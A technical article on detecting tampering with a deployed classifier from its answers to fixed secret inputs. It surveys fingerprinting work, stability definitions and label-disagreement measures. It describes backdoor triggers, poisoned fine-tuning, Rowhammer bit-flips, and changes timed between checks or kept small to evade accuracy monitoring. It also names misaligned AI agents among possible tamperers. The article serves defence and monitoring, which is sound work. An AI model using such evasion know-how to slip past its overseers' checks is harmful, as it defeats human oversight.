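# Detecting Unauthorised Changes to a Deployed Classifier from Its Outputs on Fixed Inputs

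## A deployed classifier that its owner can only query

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. For example, it might identify the person in a photograph or the type of road sign in a picture. Many organisations train a classifier and then run it where they cannot inspect it, on a cloud provider's servers or on devices they have sold. They can still check it for changes by storing its answers to a chosen set of inputs, sending the same inputs again later, and comparing the answers. If an answer has changed, something in the deployed system has probably changed too.

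Researchers have worked on this check since 2018 under several names, including fingerprinting, tampering detection and "fragile" watermarking. A fragile mark is meant to break when the model changes, unlike a copyright mark, which is meant to survive. In *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, Gao, Cheng and Yin (2024) counted nearly twenty significant works on this check and closely related ones.

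### What a classifier computes

Most of this work concerns neural networks. A neural network passes its input x, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The last layer produces a probability P(c | x) for each category, or class, c. The classifier M returns the class with the highest probability, which is called the label and written M(x).

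Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps until its outputs fit the known correct labels of a collection of inputs. The developer keeps back another labelled collection, the test set, to measure accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the finished model labels correctly. MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, 10,000 test images and ten classes. One of the small networks that *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) trains on MNIST has 669,706 weights and labels about 98% of the test images correctly. The paper also uses VGG16, a large image model with more than 138 million weights.

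An inspector can learn almost nothing about what a model will do by reading its weights. In ordinary software, a reviewer can find any line of code that gives the wrong person access, but a neural network has no such line. Google (2025), announcing a tool for signing models, called them "an uninspectable collection of weights" and gave this as a reason why tampering with them can do so much damage.

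A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and every point in a region gets the same label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two or more classes tie for the highest probability. Deep inside a region, one class leads by a wide margin, so a small shift in the weights does not change an input's label. Inputs right next to the boundary have no such margin. Le Merrer and Trédan illustrate this with a toy network that separates two groups of points on a plane. They shifted only the first layer's weights, by 0.1, and the boundary bent slightly, leaving a few points on the wrong side. The method depends on changed weights moving the boundary, as they can, because the inputs that the boundary passes over change their labels.

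### How the owner loses sight of the model

The model owner holds the original model and wants to know whether the deployed one still matches it. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes how an owner can end up without direct access to the deployed model. A customer uploads a trained model to a cloud platform, which allocates machines and sets up an address to which users send their inputs. The platform then prepares each input, runs the model, processes the output, returns the result and bills the customer by the query. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold cloud machine-learning services at the time. The customer still has a copy of the original but cannot directly inspect the file that the platform runs.

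Le Merrer and Trédan begin instead with a company that has put its model on devices in the field. The devices answer classification requests through their normal interface, but the company may have no practical way to read their memory.

In both settings the owner has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights. He et al. consider services that return every class's probability, the few most likely labels, or only the top label. Le Merrer and Trédan assume the service returns only the top label. This is the hardest case for the owner, so a method that works there also works when the service returns more. It is also realistic, because security researchers advise services to withhold probabilities, which help outsiders copy the model.

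### Who might change it

Tampering here means any change to the deployed model that its owner or authorised operator did not make, whatever the motive and whether or not it causes harm. This broad definition is useful because different kinds of parties might make such changes.

An outside attacker can exploit a flaw in a network protocol while the owner uploads the model to the cloud, or a flaw in the cloud's storage system afterwards. If the model recognises faces for a door lock or a surveillance camera, the attacker may want to open the door or walk past the camera unrecognised.

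The host may change the model simply to save money. It has full read and write access to the customer's model, and it pays for the memory and computing time the model uses. He et al. cite a compression method that shrinks VGG-16 by a factor of 49 and reduces its accuracy by only 0.33%. A customer who pays for the full model but gets the compressed one is unlikely to notice from a few everyday queries.

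People inside the owner's organisation could also tamper with the classifier. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, warns that a malicious or compromised insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists insiders as possible culprits alongside nation-states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents, though it is concerned with the most advanced general-purpose systems, not small classifiers.

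Sometimes the host causes a change by accident, by installing a faulty update or getting a setting wrong. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi language models so that other firms can host them. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that the company investigated complaints about poor benchmark scores and traced a significant portion of them to misused decoding parameters, the settings that govern how a language model picks each next word. A language model is not a classifier with a short list of labels, but its owner is in much the same position. A wrong setting does not modify the weights, though from outside it can look as if they have been modified.

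### Kinds of modification

Experiments on tampering detection keep returning to a handful of operations:

- Trojaning (also called backdooring) makes the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a secret trigger. In an example from He and colleagues, a face-recognition model works normally until somebody puts on a particular pair of glasses, and then it labels the wearer "A. J. Buckley", whoever it is.
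- Fine-tuning continues the training on a small batch of new data, which shifts the weights.
- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance as an 8-bit integer in place of a 32-bit floating-point number.
- Flooring sets every weight below a small threshold to zero, which saves storage.
- Watermarking plants information in the weights to mark whose model it is, for example by training the model to give agreed answers to a few peculiar queries.
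- Bit-flipping changes single bits of the weights in memory while the model is running.

Fine-tuning, quantisation and flooring are common engineering operations. Developers routinely quantise models to fit them onto phones and other small devices, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute's guide to attacks on AI systems. Whether such an operation counts as tampering depends on who does it and when. Le Merrer and Trédan count any of them as an attack once the owner has deployed a model built for a precise purpose. For language models, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats quantisation as a way for a host to cut costs dishonestly, by serving a 4-bit model in place of the 16-bit reference version.

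Fine-tuning can also be malicious if an attacker picks the data. He et al. reproduced such an attack on a traffic-sign classifier that had 95.6% accuracy. After fine-tuning on poisoned examples, the model misclassified 98.6% of stop signs.

Unlike the other methods, bit-flipping needs no access to the model's file. In the best-known version, Rowhammer, a program on the same machine activates certain rows of memory so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge and their bits flip. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer to plant trojans in two image classifiers on three ordinary memory chips. Inputs with the trigger were assigned to the attacker's chosen class close to 90% of the time, and accuracy on normal inputs stayed above 83%.

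A competent attacker tries to keep accuracy nearly unchanged. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a published trojan for a face-recognition model that lowered accuracy on the original test data by an average of only 2.35%. An owner who occasionally re-measures accuracy and looks for a large drop could easily miss such a small change.

### Why the owner does not simply compare hashes

An owner who can read the deployed files can check them with a cryptographic hash function, which works much better than querying the classifier and requires no test inputs. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing even one bit of the file will, in practice, produce a different string. The owner computes the hash before deployment and compares it with the hash of the deployed file. If the two match, the file is unchanged, and so are the weights it contains.

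Industry has settled on tools for checking a model's files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format that lists all of a model's files and their hashes under one digital signature, so that edits to the list can also be detected. CoSAI recommends that whoever runs the model check the signature and hashes as close to use as possible, ideally just before loading the weights from disk into memory. A hash of the file on disk cannot reveal a bit that flips in memory afterwards.

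The remote owner cannot compute a hash of a file on someone else's machine. The owner can ask the host for one but, as He and colleagues point out, must then trust the host's answer. A dishonest host can keep the original file, report its correct hash, and serve users a different model. Even if the host sends back the whole original file, the owner learns only that the host still has it. Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs are meant to tie the evidence to the program that is actually running, but they need special machinery on the host's side, which an owner with ordinary query access does not have.

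So the owner can check only the model's outputs. These are useful because they come from whichever model is answering queries at that moment, provided the host cannot distinguish the check from normal traffic and treat it differently. This is why He and colleagues want their test inputs to look like natural ones.

### Why the inputs stay fixed

An owner who watches a classifier's answers to live inputs cannot easily tell a change in the model from a change in the data. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier used to label 8 signs in every 100 as stop signs, and this month it labels 5. Someone may have tampered with it, but the cars may instead have spent more of the month on motorways, where there are few stop signs, or snow may have covered some of the signs. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "out-of-distribution" for data collected at a different time, and possibly under different conditions,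 from the training data. Such shifts in the data can alter the statistics of a model's answers even when its weights stay the same.

The owner stores a secret set of images and records the label that the original model gives to each. The stored images are called markers, and together with their recorded labels they form the key. Because the owner always submits exactly the same images, a different label cannot come from a change in the input. If the classifier is also deterministic, meaning that an unchanged model always gives the same label to the same input, then a marker labelled "stop" in March and "speed limit" in June shows that the served system has changed. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that false alarms cannot happen under this assumption.

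If the classifier is deterministic, a changed answer to a fixed input means that something in the served system has changed, though not necessarily the weights. A cloud platform prepares each input before the model receives it, and a new routine for resizing images could change a label with every weight intact. The owner has to find the cause by other means. Some deployed models give varying answers to an identical input, and for these a single changed answer is much weaker evidence of a change.

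The owner also doesn't need to know the right answer for any image, because the check compares the model's label only with the label it gave earlier. An image that the original model gets wrong can therefore serve as a marker. Le Merrer and Trédan even try images made of random pixels, which have no right answer.

The same pattern occurs today with language models. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, adapted from a Moonshot AI tool, sends an official set of prompts to an outside host of the Kimi K2 model. It compares the host's behaviour, chiefly when and how the model calls external tools, with a stored baseline from Moonshot's own service.

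A changed label shows that the classifier has changed, but the labels may all stay the same if the decision boundary moved only in places away from every marker. An attacker who plants a trojan relies on this.

### Where the idea came from

He, Zhang and Lee released *VerIDeep* in August 2018, and Le Merrer and Trédan released *TamperNN* in March 2019. The two groups seem to have had the idea independently. *TamperNN* does not cite *VerIDeep* and presents itself as introducing the problem. The 2019 conference version of *VerIDeep*, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, also claims to be the first work to verify a network's integrity with a few carefully designed queries. Gao and colleagues credit He's group with posing the problem first, and the release dates support this.

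He and colleagues mostly worked on choosing inputs, searching for images on which a tiny change in the weights makes the largest possible difference to the output. Le Merrer and Trédan also proposed ways to choose inputs, but they began by defining what the owner is testing for. They call the model as observed at the start the snapshot, and they call a model stable over a period if, at every moment in that period, no query could reveal a difference between it and the snapshot. Detecting tampering then means detecting that the model is not stable.

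## Defining stability as indistinguishability from an earlier snapshot

Le Merrer and Trédan define a stable model in a few short steps. They start with what the owner can observe, then define when two models count as different, and finally introduce time.

Let X be the set of all possible inputs and C the set of classes. Under Definition 1, the owner may send the deployed model M any input x in X and gets back one label, M(x), from C. The input need not resemble those the model normally receives.

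Under Definition 3, two models M and M′ are distinguishable if and only if X contains an input x for which M(x) ≠ M′(x). Otherwise they are indistinguishable, so their decision boundaries divide X in the same way and each region has the same label in both.

No owner can compare two image classifiers on every input in X. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible levels of brightness, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 1,889 digits. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore add a version of indistinguishability that an owner can use, in which two models M and M′ are indistinguishable on a finite set of inputs α if M(x) = M′(x) for every x in α.

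Definition 5 extends indistinguishability to the period from t0 to te, during which the owner monitors the model. M_t0 is the snapshot, and M_t is whatever model is answering at a later moment t. The model is stable over the period if M_t remains indistinguishable from M_t0, meaning that M_t(x) = M_t0(x) for every x in X and every t from t0 to te.

Because the definition covers every input and every moment, the owner can disprove stability much more easily than prove it. One changed label at any moment is enough to disprove it, while matching answers, however many, leave other inputs and moments unchecked.

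### A classifier with ten possible inputs

Suppose a classifier takes a whole number from 0 to 9 and outputs "low" or "high". The original model outputs "high" for 5 and above. Somebody modifies it, and it now outputs "high" only for 6 and above.

The two models are distinguishable, but only on input 5. An owner who stored the answers to 0, 3 and 8 gets "low", "low" and "high" from both, so the models are indistinguishable on the set {0, 3, 8}. To distinguish them, the owner would have to add 5 itself to the set, because the models also agree on the neighbouring inputs 4 and 6.

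With only ten possible inputs, the owner could try them all. For a large network, even the best possible strategy can fail. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), a study of how outsiders copy a model by querying it, constructs small networks that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. If the output depends on four pixels with 256 levels each, that fraction can be one input in 4.3 billion, and an outsider needs about that many queries to find it in the worst case.

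Jagielski and colleagues also proved that testing whether two networks agree on all inputs is NP-hard, even with access to both sets of weights, so no known method settles every case in a practical amount of time once the networks are large. An owner who finds that two model files have different hashes knows that the files differ, but may be unable to tell whether the models ever behave differently.

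### Different weights, same model

The definition concerns behaviour, so a model can count as unchanged even if its parameters have changed. Suppose the toy classifier computes the score 2x − 9 and answers "high" when the score is positive. If someone changes the 9 to 9.4, the point where the score crosses zero moves from x = 4.5 to x = 4.7. No whole number lies between these values, so all ten labels stay the same and the model counts as unchanged. Changing the 9 to 11 moves the crossing to 5.5, which gives the modified model described above.

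In many real networks, the weights can also change without changing any output. Jagielski and colleagues describe how this happens in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. For example, if a unit multiplies its input by 2 and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, an input of 5 becomes 10 and then 30. If the incoming weight is doubled to 4 and the outgoing weight is halved to 1.5, the same input becomes 20 and then 30 again. Reordering the units within a layer, or adding a unit that never contributes anything, also leaves the outputs unchanged. At best, therefore, queries can narrow a model down to a set of networks that all produce the same outputs.

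Le Merrer and Trédan floored one of their MNIST networks at a very low threshold, 0.003, which changed some weights but left accuracy at 98.49%. They describe the two versions as indistinguishable on the MNIST test set. The accuracy figure alone would not establish that, because it would also stay the same if the network had corrected its answer on one image and made a new error on another.

Conversely, the same weights can give different answers. Leshin, Shah and colleagues, in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), monitor language models by repeatedly sending a fixed set of prompts. They define stability much as Le Merrer and Trédan do, but compare distributions of answers because a language model's answers to the same prompt vary. In December 2025 their monitor flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed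 and that the company had switched to another hardware provider. A user who needs consistent answers would want to know about this, but for an owner looking for an intruder it would be a false alarm.

### What the owner can see

Whether two models are distinguishable also depends on what the service returns. Suppose the toy service turns its score s into a probability of "high" using the usual formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For input 5, the original model has a score of 1 and a probability of 73%, while the version with the crossing at 4.7 has a score of 0.6 and a probability of 65%. An owner who sees probabilities can tell these two models apart with a single query, but an owner who sees only labels never can, because both models give the same label for all ten inputs.

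A model can be stable when observed through one interface and unstable through another. Defining stability by labels alone, as Le Merrer and Trédan do, leaves more modifications undetectable in principle than a definition that uses more detailed outputs.

### Improvements count as changes

The definition doesn't use true labels, so a repair breaks stability just as sabotage does. If the correct label is "high" for numbers from 6 upward, the modification to the toy model corrected a mistake, but the modified model still fails the check.

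In Le Merrer and Trédan's experiments, quantising one MNIST network raised its accuracy from 98.49% to 98.51%, a net gain of two images in 10,000. The quantised network must have labelled at least two images differently from the original, so the two versions are distinguishable.

This strictness is justified because an organisation that has tested a model for safety has tested only that particular model. Leshin and colleagues point out that after a silent change, earlier safety validation may no longer apply, even if average accuracy has gone up. However, the owner cannot tell from a failed check alone whether the change is dangerous or trivial, and has to look at which labels changed and how many.

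### Between the checks

Stability covers every moment from t0 to te, but the owner observes the model only by querying it. Suppose the owner of the toy classifier queries input 5 on 1 March and again on 1 April. An attacker moves the crossing to 5.5 on 10 March and moves it back on 20 March. Both queries return "high", so the owner has no evidence that the model was unstable in March and cannot get any by querying later.

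The same gap exists in remote attestation, in which a device proves to a distant verifier what software it is running. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) describes malware that infects a device, carries out its task and erases itself before the next check. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check, time of use".) The paper's remedy, RATA, needs support on the device. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains that one version of RATA stores the time of the latest change to the program memory in a protected place. At the next check, the verifier compares that time with the time of the last legitimate update. If the stored time is later, someone has made an unauthorised change, even if the software now appears unmodified.

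An owner with only query access has no such record, and can only check more often or at times that an attacker cannot predict. If a modification lasts ten days, a single check at a random time in the month has roughly a one in three chance of falling within that period. Leshin and colleagues typically collect a new set of answers every few hours, which makes missing a change much less likely, but one that lasts twenty minutes can still fall between two rounds.

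If somebody tampers with the model before t0, the snapshot already contains the change, and the tampered model can still count as stable. Le Merrer and Trédan avoid this problem by assuming that the owner records the labels before deployment, while the model is fully under the owner's control. A customer who never held the original model has to use the service's first answers as the snapshot and assume that they came from an untampered model.

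### Authorised updates

When the owner releases a new version that gives any input a new label, the old snapshot is out of date. The owner has to run every marker through the new model before deployment, record the labels, and start a new monitoring period. If the toy classifier's owner releases the version that labels inputs "high" from 6 upwards, the recorded label for 5 becomes "low", and a "high" label for 5 should then raise an alarm. The owner may also want different markers, because the crossing is now between 5 and 6 instead of between 4 and 5.

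Leshin and colleagues' monitor automatically takes the most recent set of answers as the new baseline when the evidence for a change passes a threshold. This suits an outside observer who wants a dated log of changes. An owner who suspects tampering should find the cause before resetting the baseline, or the tampered model will become the standard for all later checks.

Stability depends only on labels, so it cannot show whether a change was tampering, which depends on who made it. An attacker can change weights without changing any label, and an authorised engineer can change labels. Le Merrer and Trédan's argument that false alarms cannot happen therefore holds only if the model is deterministic and nobody has made an authorised change since the snapshot.

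A company that controls its own releases can check its release log, but others have to ask the host, which may not give them details. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports asking several language model providers about suspected changes. Two of them, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

### The link to program checking

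Le Merrer and Trédan call their method "a form of result checking" and cite Manuel Blum's *Program checking* (1991). Blum, a computer scientist, had proposed checking each answer as a program produces it, instead of proving the program correct once and for all.

*Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) reproduces Blum's definition of a program checker. Let π be a computational problem, P a program meant to solve it, and I the input of interest. The checker receives I and a number k that sets the required confidence. It may query P any number of times but cannot inspect its internals. With probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, the checker must output CORRECT if P is correct on all inputs, and BUGGY if P is wrong on I. The definition does not constrain the checker's output when P is right on I but wrong on some other input.

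Kompella and Adleman's own checker shows how this can work without access to the right answer. It is for programs that compute the remainder of aᵇ after division by m, a basic operation in cryptography. Since aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ, the checker can test whether the program's answers are consistent with each other. For example, if a = 2, m = 11 and the program returns 10 for 2⁵, 8 for 2³ and 3 for 2⁸, the answers are consistent because 10 × 8 = 80, which leaves remainder 3. If the program had returned 9 for 2⁵, the product would have been 72, which leaves remainder 6, and the mismatch would have revealed the mistake. The full checker first tests that the program is right on enough exponents, then repeats the consistency test with random ones.

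No equation connects an image classifier's label for one photograph with its label for another, and nobody can write down π, the function the classifier is supposed to compute. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore use the snapshot in place of π, treating the original model's outputs as the correct answers.

That turns their method into the trivial checker that Kompella and Adleman dismiss. Every computable problem, they note, has a checker that runs a correct program and compares the answers. They consider it useless because they want checkers that are much faster than solving the problem again. The model owner can use it by running the correct program in advance on a few markers and storing the results. But the owner's check then covers only those markers, whereas Blum's checker verifies the answer a user has just received, so a key of 0, 3 and 8 does not protect a user who sends the toy model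 a 5.

Kompella and Adleman point out that a checker tests the entire computation, including the hardware and the operating system. A check on fixed inputs has the same advantage, so a new server can trigger it.

### Other definitions an owner could choose

Jagielski and colleagues rank the ways a copied model can match the original, from strictest to loosest: identical weights, the same output on every input, agreement on inputs drawn from some chosen distribution, and accuracy on the task. When the outputs are labels, the second is Le Merrer and Trédan's indistinguishability. An owner could define stability by any of the four.

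The choice matters even for the toy classifier. Suppose the true boundary for "high" numbers is 6. The table compares three modifications of the original model, whose score crosses zero at 4.5. In the last column, labels may differ on up to 10% of inputs.

| Crossing moved to | Equal weights | Same label on every input | Equal accuracy | Up to 10% of labels may differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | changed | unchanged | unchanged (90%) | unchanged |
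| 5.5 | changed | changed | changed (90% to 100%) | unchanged |
| 6.5 | changed | changed | unchanged (90%) | changed |

**Equal weights** is the definition closest to what most people mean by tampering. Le Merrer and Trédan now use it themselves, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), written with Chauvin, Lalanne and others. They write θ0 for a language model's initial parameters and θ1 for its later ones, and define "no change" as θ0 = θ1, though they still observe only outputs. This definition does not cover some of the changes they list, such as new system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and different graphics processors, because neither alters the weights. They also say they want to detect changes whatever the origin, which is closer to the older definition by behaviour.

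An owner who defines stability as equal weights can check it with one comparison, if the host cooperates. This matters most for a trojan. Le Merrer and Trédan's definition also covers trojans, because X includes the inputs that carry the trigger, but the owner would have to send one of those inputs to detect the change. Comparing weights doesn't require a trigger input. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once, at startup, inside protected hardware that signs the result. A remote verifier compares the signed hash with the expected one. Later answers refer back to the same hash, so the assurance depends on the hardware keeping the loaded weights intact.

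Cryptographic proofs of each computation don't rely on such hardware, but they are still slow to produce. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the most efficient earlier system took about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary eight-processor deployment took to process the prompt. Such systems also prove the result for an integer approximation of the model, which can differ from the arithmetic the server uses. An owner can't use any of these methods without the host's cooperation and must rely on outputs, which may show that the weights differ but can never confirm that they are equal.

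**Equal accuracy** is closer to what users care about, and it lets harmless changes pass. But the owner needs true labels to measure it, and new mistakes can be offset by corrected ones. In the last row of the table, the original model is wrong only about 5 and the modified one only about 6. Both score 90%, although they disagree on two inputs out of ten. An owner who checks only accuracy could therefore miss an attacker's change that lets one particular face open a door.

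*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, gives an exact definition of **equality up to a tolerance**. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if their outputs differ by no more than ε on at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs in S. The ε allows small numerical differences, such as those from rounding, and the δ allows larger ones on a few inputs. When the outputs are only labels, such as "low" and "high", ε has little use because two labels either match or don't. The toy model with the crossing at 5.5 passes when δ is 0.1 and fails when it is 0.05.

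The owner gains a claim that a random sample can support. Research on program checking made the same trade-off. *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) requires a check to reliably reject answers that are far from correct, but not to catch every error. To check whether a program has sorted a long list, the method picks a few random entries and looks each one up as if the list were in order. Each lookup takes only about twenty steps in a list of a million entries. Many lookups fail if the list is badly sorted, but a list with only two neighbouring entries swapped will probably pass.

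Tolerating a small share δ of changed outputs may not matter for sorting, but it can matter a great deal for a classifier. A trojan affects a tiny share of inputs by design, so any useful δ would let it pass. Ergün and colleagues warn that a badly chosen measure of distance can make a test worthless, and the share of changed labels is a poor measure of harm when one of those labels unlocks a door.

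Tolerance also lets small changes add up. If the toy model's crossing moves from 4.5 to 5.5 and later to 6.5, each step changes one label in ten. An owner who accepts changes to 10% of labels and takes a new snapshot after every successful check will accept both steps, even though the final model differs from the original on two inputs. Requiring exact equality prevents this drift on a fixed set of inputs, because if each version matches the one before it, the last matches the first. An owner who allows a tolerance should therefore keep comparing with M_t0. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* instead compares adjacent runs of 24 hourly answers, which works well for dating a sudden change but could miss a slow one.

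## Measuring the difference between two models on a test set

Two models either match on every input in a set or they don't, but an owner who finds a mismatch will usually want to know how large it is. Le Merrer and Trédan define a measure for this, because the modified models that interest them are slight alterations of the original. Their Definition 4 takes two models M and M′ and a set of inputs S, and gives the share of inputs in S on which the labels differ:

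Δ(M, M′, S) = (1/|S|) × the sum of δ(M(x), M′(x)) over every x in S

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and δ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match.

The original toy classifier and the version that outputs "high" only from 6 upwards disagree only on input 5, so Δ = 1/10 over all ten inputs. For the same two classifiers, Δ = 0 on the set {0, 3, 8} and Δ = 1 on the set {5}. A value of Δ therefore means little unless one knows which inputs were used.

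The difference Δ is zero on S exactly when the two models are indistinguishable on S, because a sum of zeros and ones is zero only if every term is zero. A single changed label makes Δ at least 1/|S|.

The same idea works when inputs come from a probability distribution instead of a list. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification*, define the distance between two networks as the probability that they label a random input differently. They use a network with six weights and two classes to show why distance between weights is a poor substitute. Raising two of the weights by 0.2 each changed the labels of 85% of inputs, while another set of weights, fourteen times as far from the original, changed only 14%. Those figures are for inputs clustered around the centre of a square, and they became 91% and 8% when inputs were spread evenly over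 the square.

### Why accuracy can stay still while labels change

Suppose the original model labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly. After a modification, 550 images that it used to get wrong become right, and 450 that it used to get right become wrong. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, but 1,000 labels have changed, so Δ is 0.10.

The general relation follows from sorting the changed images into groups. Let r be the share of all images that become right, w the share that become wrong, and o the share that move from one wrong label to another. With e for the original model's error rate and e′ for the modified model's:

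Δ = r + w + o

e − e′ = r − w

The difference between r and w cannot be larger than their sum, so |e − e′| ≤ Δ. For the upper limit, note that each image has only one correct label. Wherever the two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreements cannot outnumber the two models' errors added together. Hence:

|e − e′| ≤ Δ ≤ e + e′

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves the upper limit. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives both the upper and lower limits and adds that Δ can never exceed 1. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) works out the limits for accuracies of 90% and 91%. Δ is smallest, at 1%, when the new model only corrects mistakes, and largest, at 19%, when the two models never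 make a mistake on the same image. The example above falls exactly halfway between these limits.

Accuracy tightly limits how often two models can disagree only when both are very accurate. Two models that are each 99.5% accurate can disagree on at most 1% of inputs, but two that are each 76% accurate can disagree on as many as 48%.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) measured both quantities on trained models converted with the standard software for running them on phones and servers. One model was ResNet 50, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Rane quantised it to 8-bit integers with a converter called ONNX Runtime and compared the two versions' labels on 7,854 images. The quantised model corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, so accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points. But 4.07% of the labels, or about 320, had changed. Roughly 104 images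 therefore went from one wrong label to another, which does not affect accuracy.

Other kinds of change show the same pattern. *The Vulnerability Window* (Rane, 2026) examines quantised reward models, which score a language model's answers by quality. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same network from scratch several times on the same images. The table gives results from both studies.

| Model | What changed | Accuracy change | Δ |
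|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 (images) | 8-bit quantisation, ONNX Runtime | −0.15 points | 4.07% |
| DeiT tiny (images) | 8-bit quantisation, LiteRT | −0.06 points | 3.65% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (reward model) | 4-bit quantisation | −0.34 points | 2.68% |
| ResNet-v2-50 (images) | retraining from scratch | about none (76% each time) | 15.2% |

The last row means that an owner who has lost the original model will not recover it by training it again. Bhojanapalli and colleagues even fixed the starting weights and the order of the training data. This gave identical models on an ordinary processor, but on graphics processors, whose calculations are not perfectly repeatable, the retrained models still disagreed on 3.7% of a standard set of small photographs.

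Swapping in a different model can change far more answers. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Models with comparable scores gave different answers to 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains why gains and losses roughly cancel in compressed language models. This is surprising because a good model has many more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct, and a changed wrong answer counts as a gain only if it becomes the right one. But the models tend to give right answers with a wider lead over the runner-up, so compression changes right answers less often than wrong ones. On four-option questions, somewhat more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right. Accuracy is therefore an especially weak check for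 compression, which is one of the changes a host is most likely to make to cut costs.

Accuracy does catch conversions that go badly wrong. Rane's 8-bit versions of two small networks designed for phones lost between 2.57 and 84.25 points.

Some researchers separate good changes from bad ones. *HiFA4* (2026), which tests language models running in 4-bit arithmetic, reports newly wrong answers as a separate count. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) calls changes to the right answer ideal and changes between two wrong answers benign. This distinction is reasonable for a team planning an update, but less so for an owner looking for tampering. For example, a door camera that used to mistake an intruder for some other stranger might now mistake the intruder for a resident and open the door. Δ includes this change between two wrong answers because it counts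 every change equally.

### How small changes add up

Compare three versions of a model: the snapshot, yesterday's version and today's. If today's label for an image differs from the snapshot's, yesterday's label cannot match both. At least one of the two steps must have changed it. Counting over all the images in S gives the triangle inequality:

Δ(M₀, M₂, S) ≤ Δ(M₀, M₁, S) + Δ(M₁, M₂, S)

Wu and colleagues prove the triangle inequality for their probability version and note that a model's error rate is its distance from a perfect classifier. The limits on Δ in terms of e and e′ therefore follow from the triangle inequality, with the list of correct labels as the third model.

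Suppose someone alters a model every day for ten days, each time changing its labels for a different 100 of 10,000 test images. An owner who compares each day's labels with the previous day's always gets Δ = 0.01, below an alarm threshold of 0.02, though by the end the model differs from the snapshot by 0.10. An owner who compares each day's labels with the snapshot's gets Δ = 0.03 on the third day, which is above the threshold.

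The daily figures give only an upper bound on the total change. If later changes undo earlier ones, the model may end up where it began, with Δ = 0 against the snapshot. The owner can find the actual total only by comparing the current model with the snapshot.

Storing the labels at every check, and not just the value of Δ, is also useful because Δ doesn't show which inputs changed. A model might differ from the snapshot by 0.01 in both March and April. The same 100 images could account for both differences, or two entirely different sets of 100 could, in which case the March and April versions differ from each other by 0.02. The stored labels also let the owner compute what Klabunde and colleagues list as ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two versions in a group disagree. This includes any image whose label changes in March and changes back in April, which a comparison of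 the snapshot with the April version would miss.

Rane's conversions show that the triangle inequality can give a bound well above the actual disagreement between two models. A converter needs a small sample of images to set a quantised model's number ranges. Rane built the 8-bit ResNet 50 twice, using a different sample of 256 images each time. Each build disagreed with the original on roughly 4% of test images, so the two builds could have disagreed with each other on up to about 8%. They actually disagreed on 3.44%. An engineer who rebuilds a quantised model with the same software and settings but a different sample can therefore change about one label in thirty, and the owner would need a new snapshot.

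### From a sample to everything the model might be asked

Often the owner cares less about the 10,000 test images than about the millions of images that users will send. If S is a random sample of those images, then Δ on S estimates the share of users' images whose labels have changed. Each sampled image either changed its label or didn't, as in a series of coin tosses, so the standard error of the estimate is:

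√(Δ(1 − Δ)/n)

where n is the sample size. For Δ = 0.10 and n = 10,000, this is 0.003. Twice the standard error in either direction covers the true value about 95% of the time, which here means roughly 9.4% to 10.6%. With n = 300 the range widens to about 6.5% to 13.5%.

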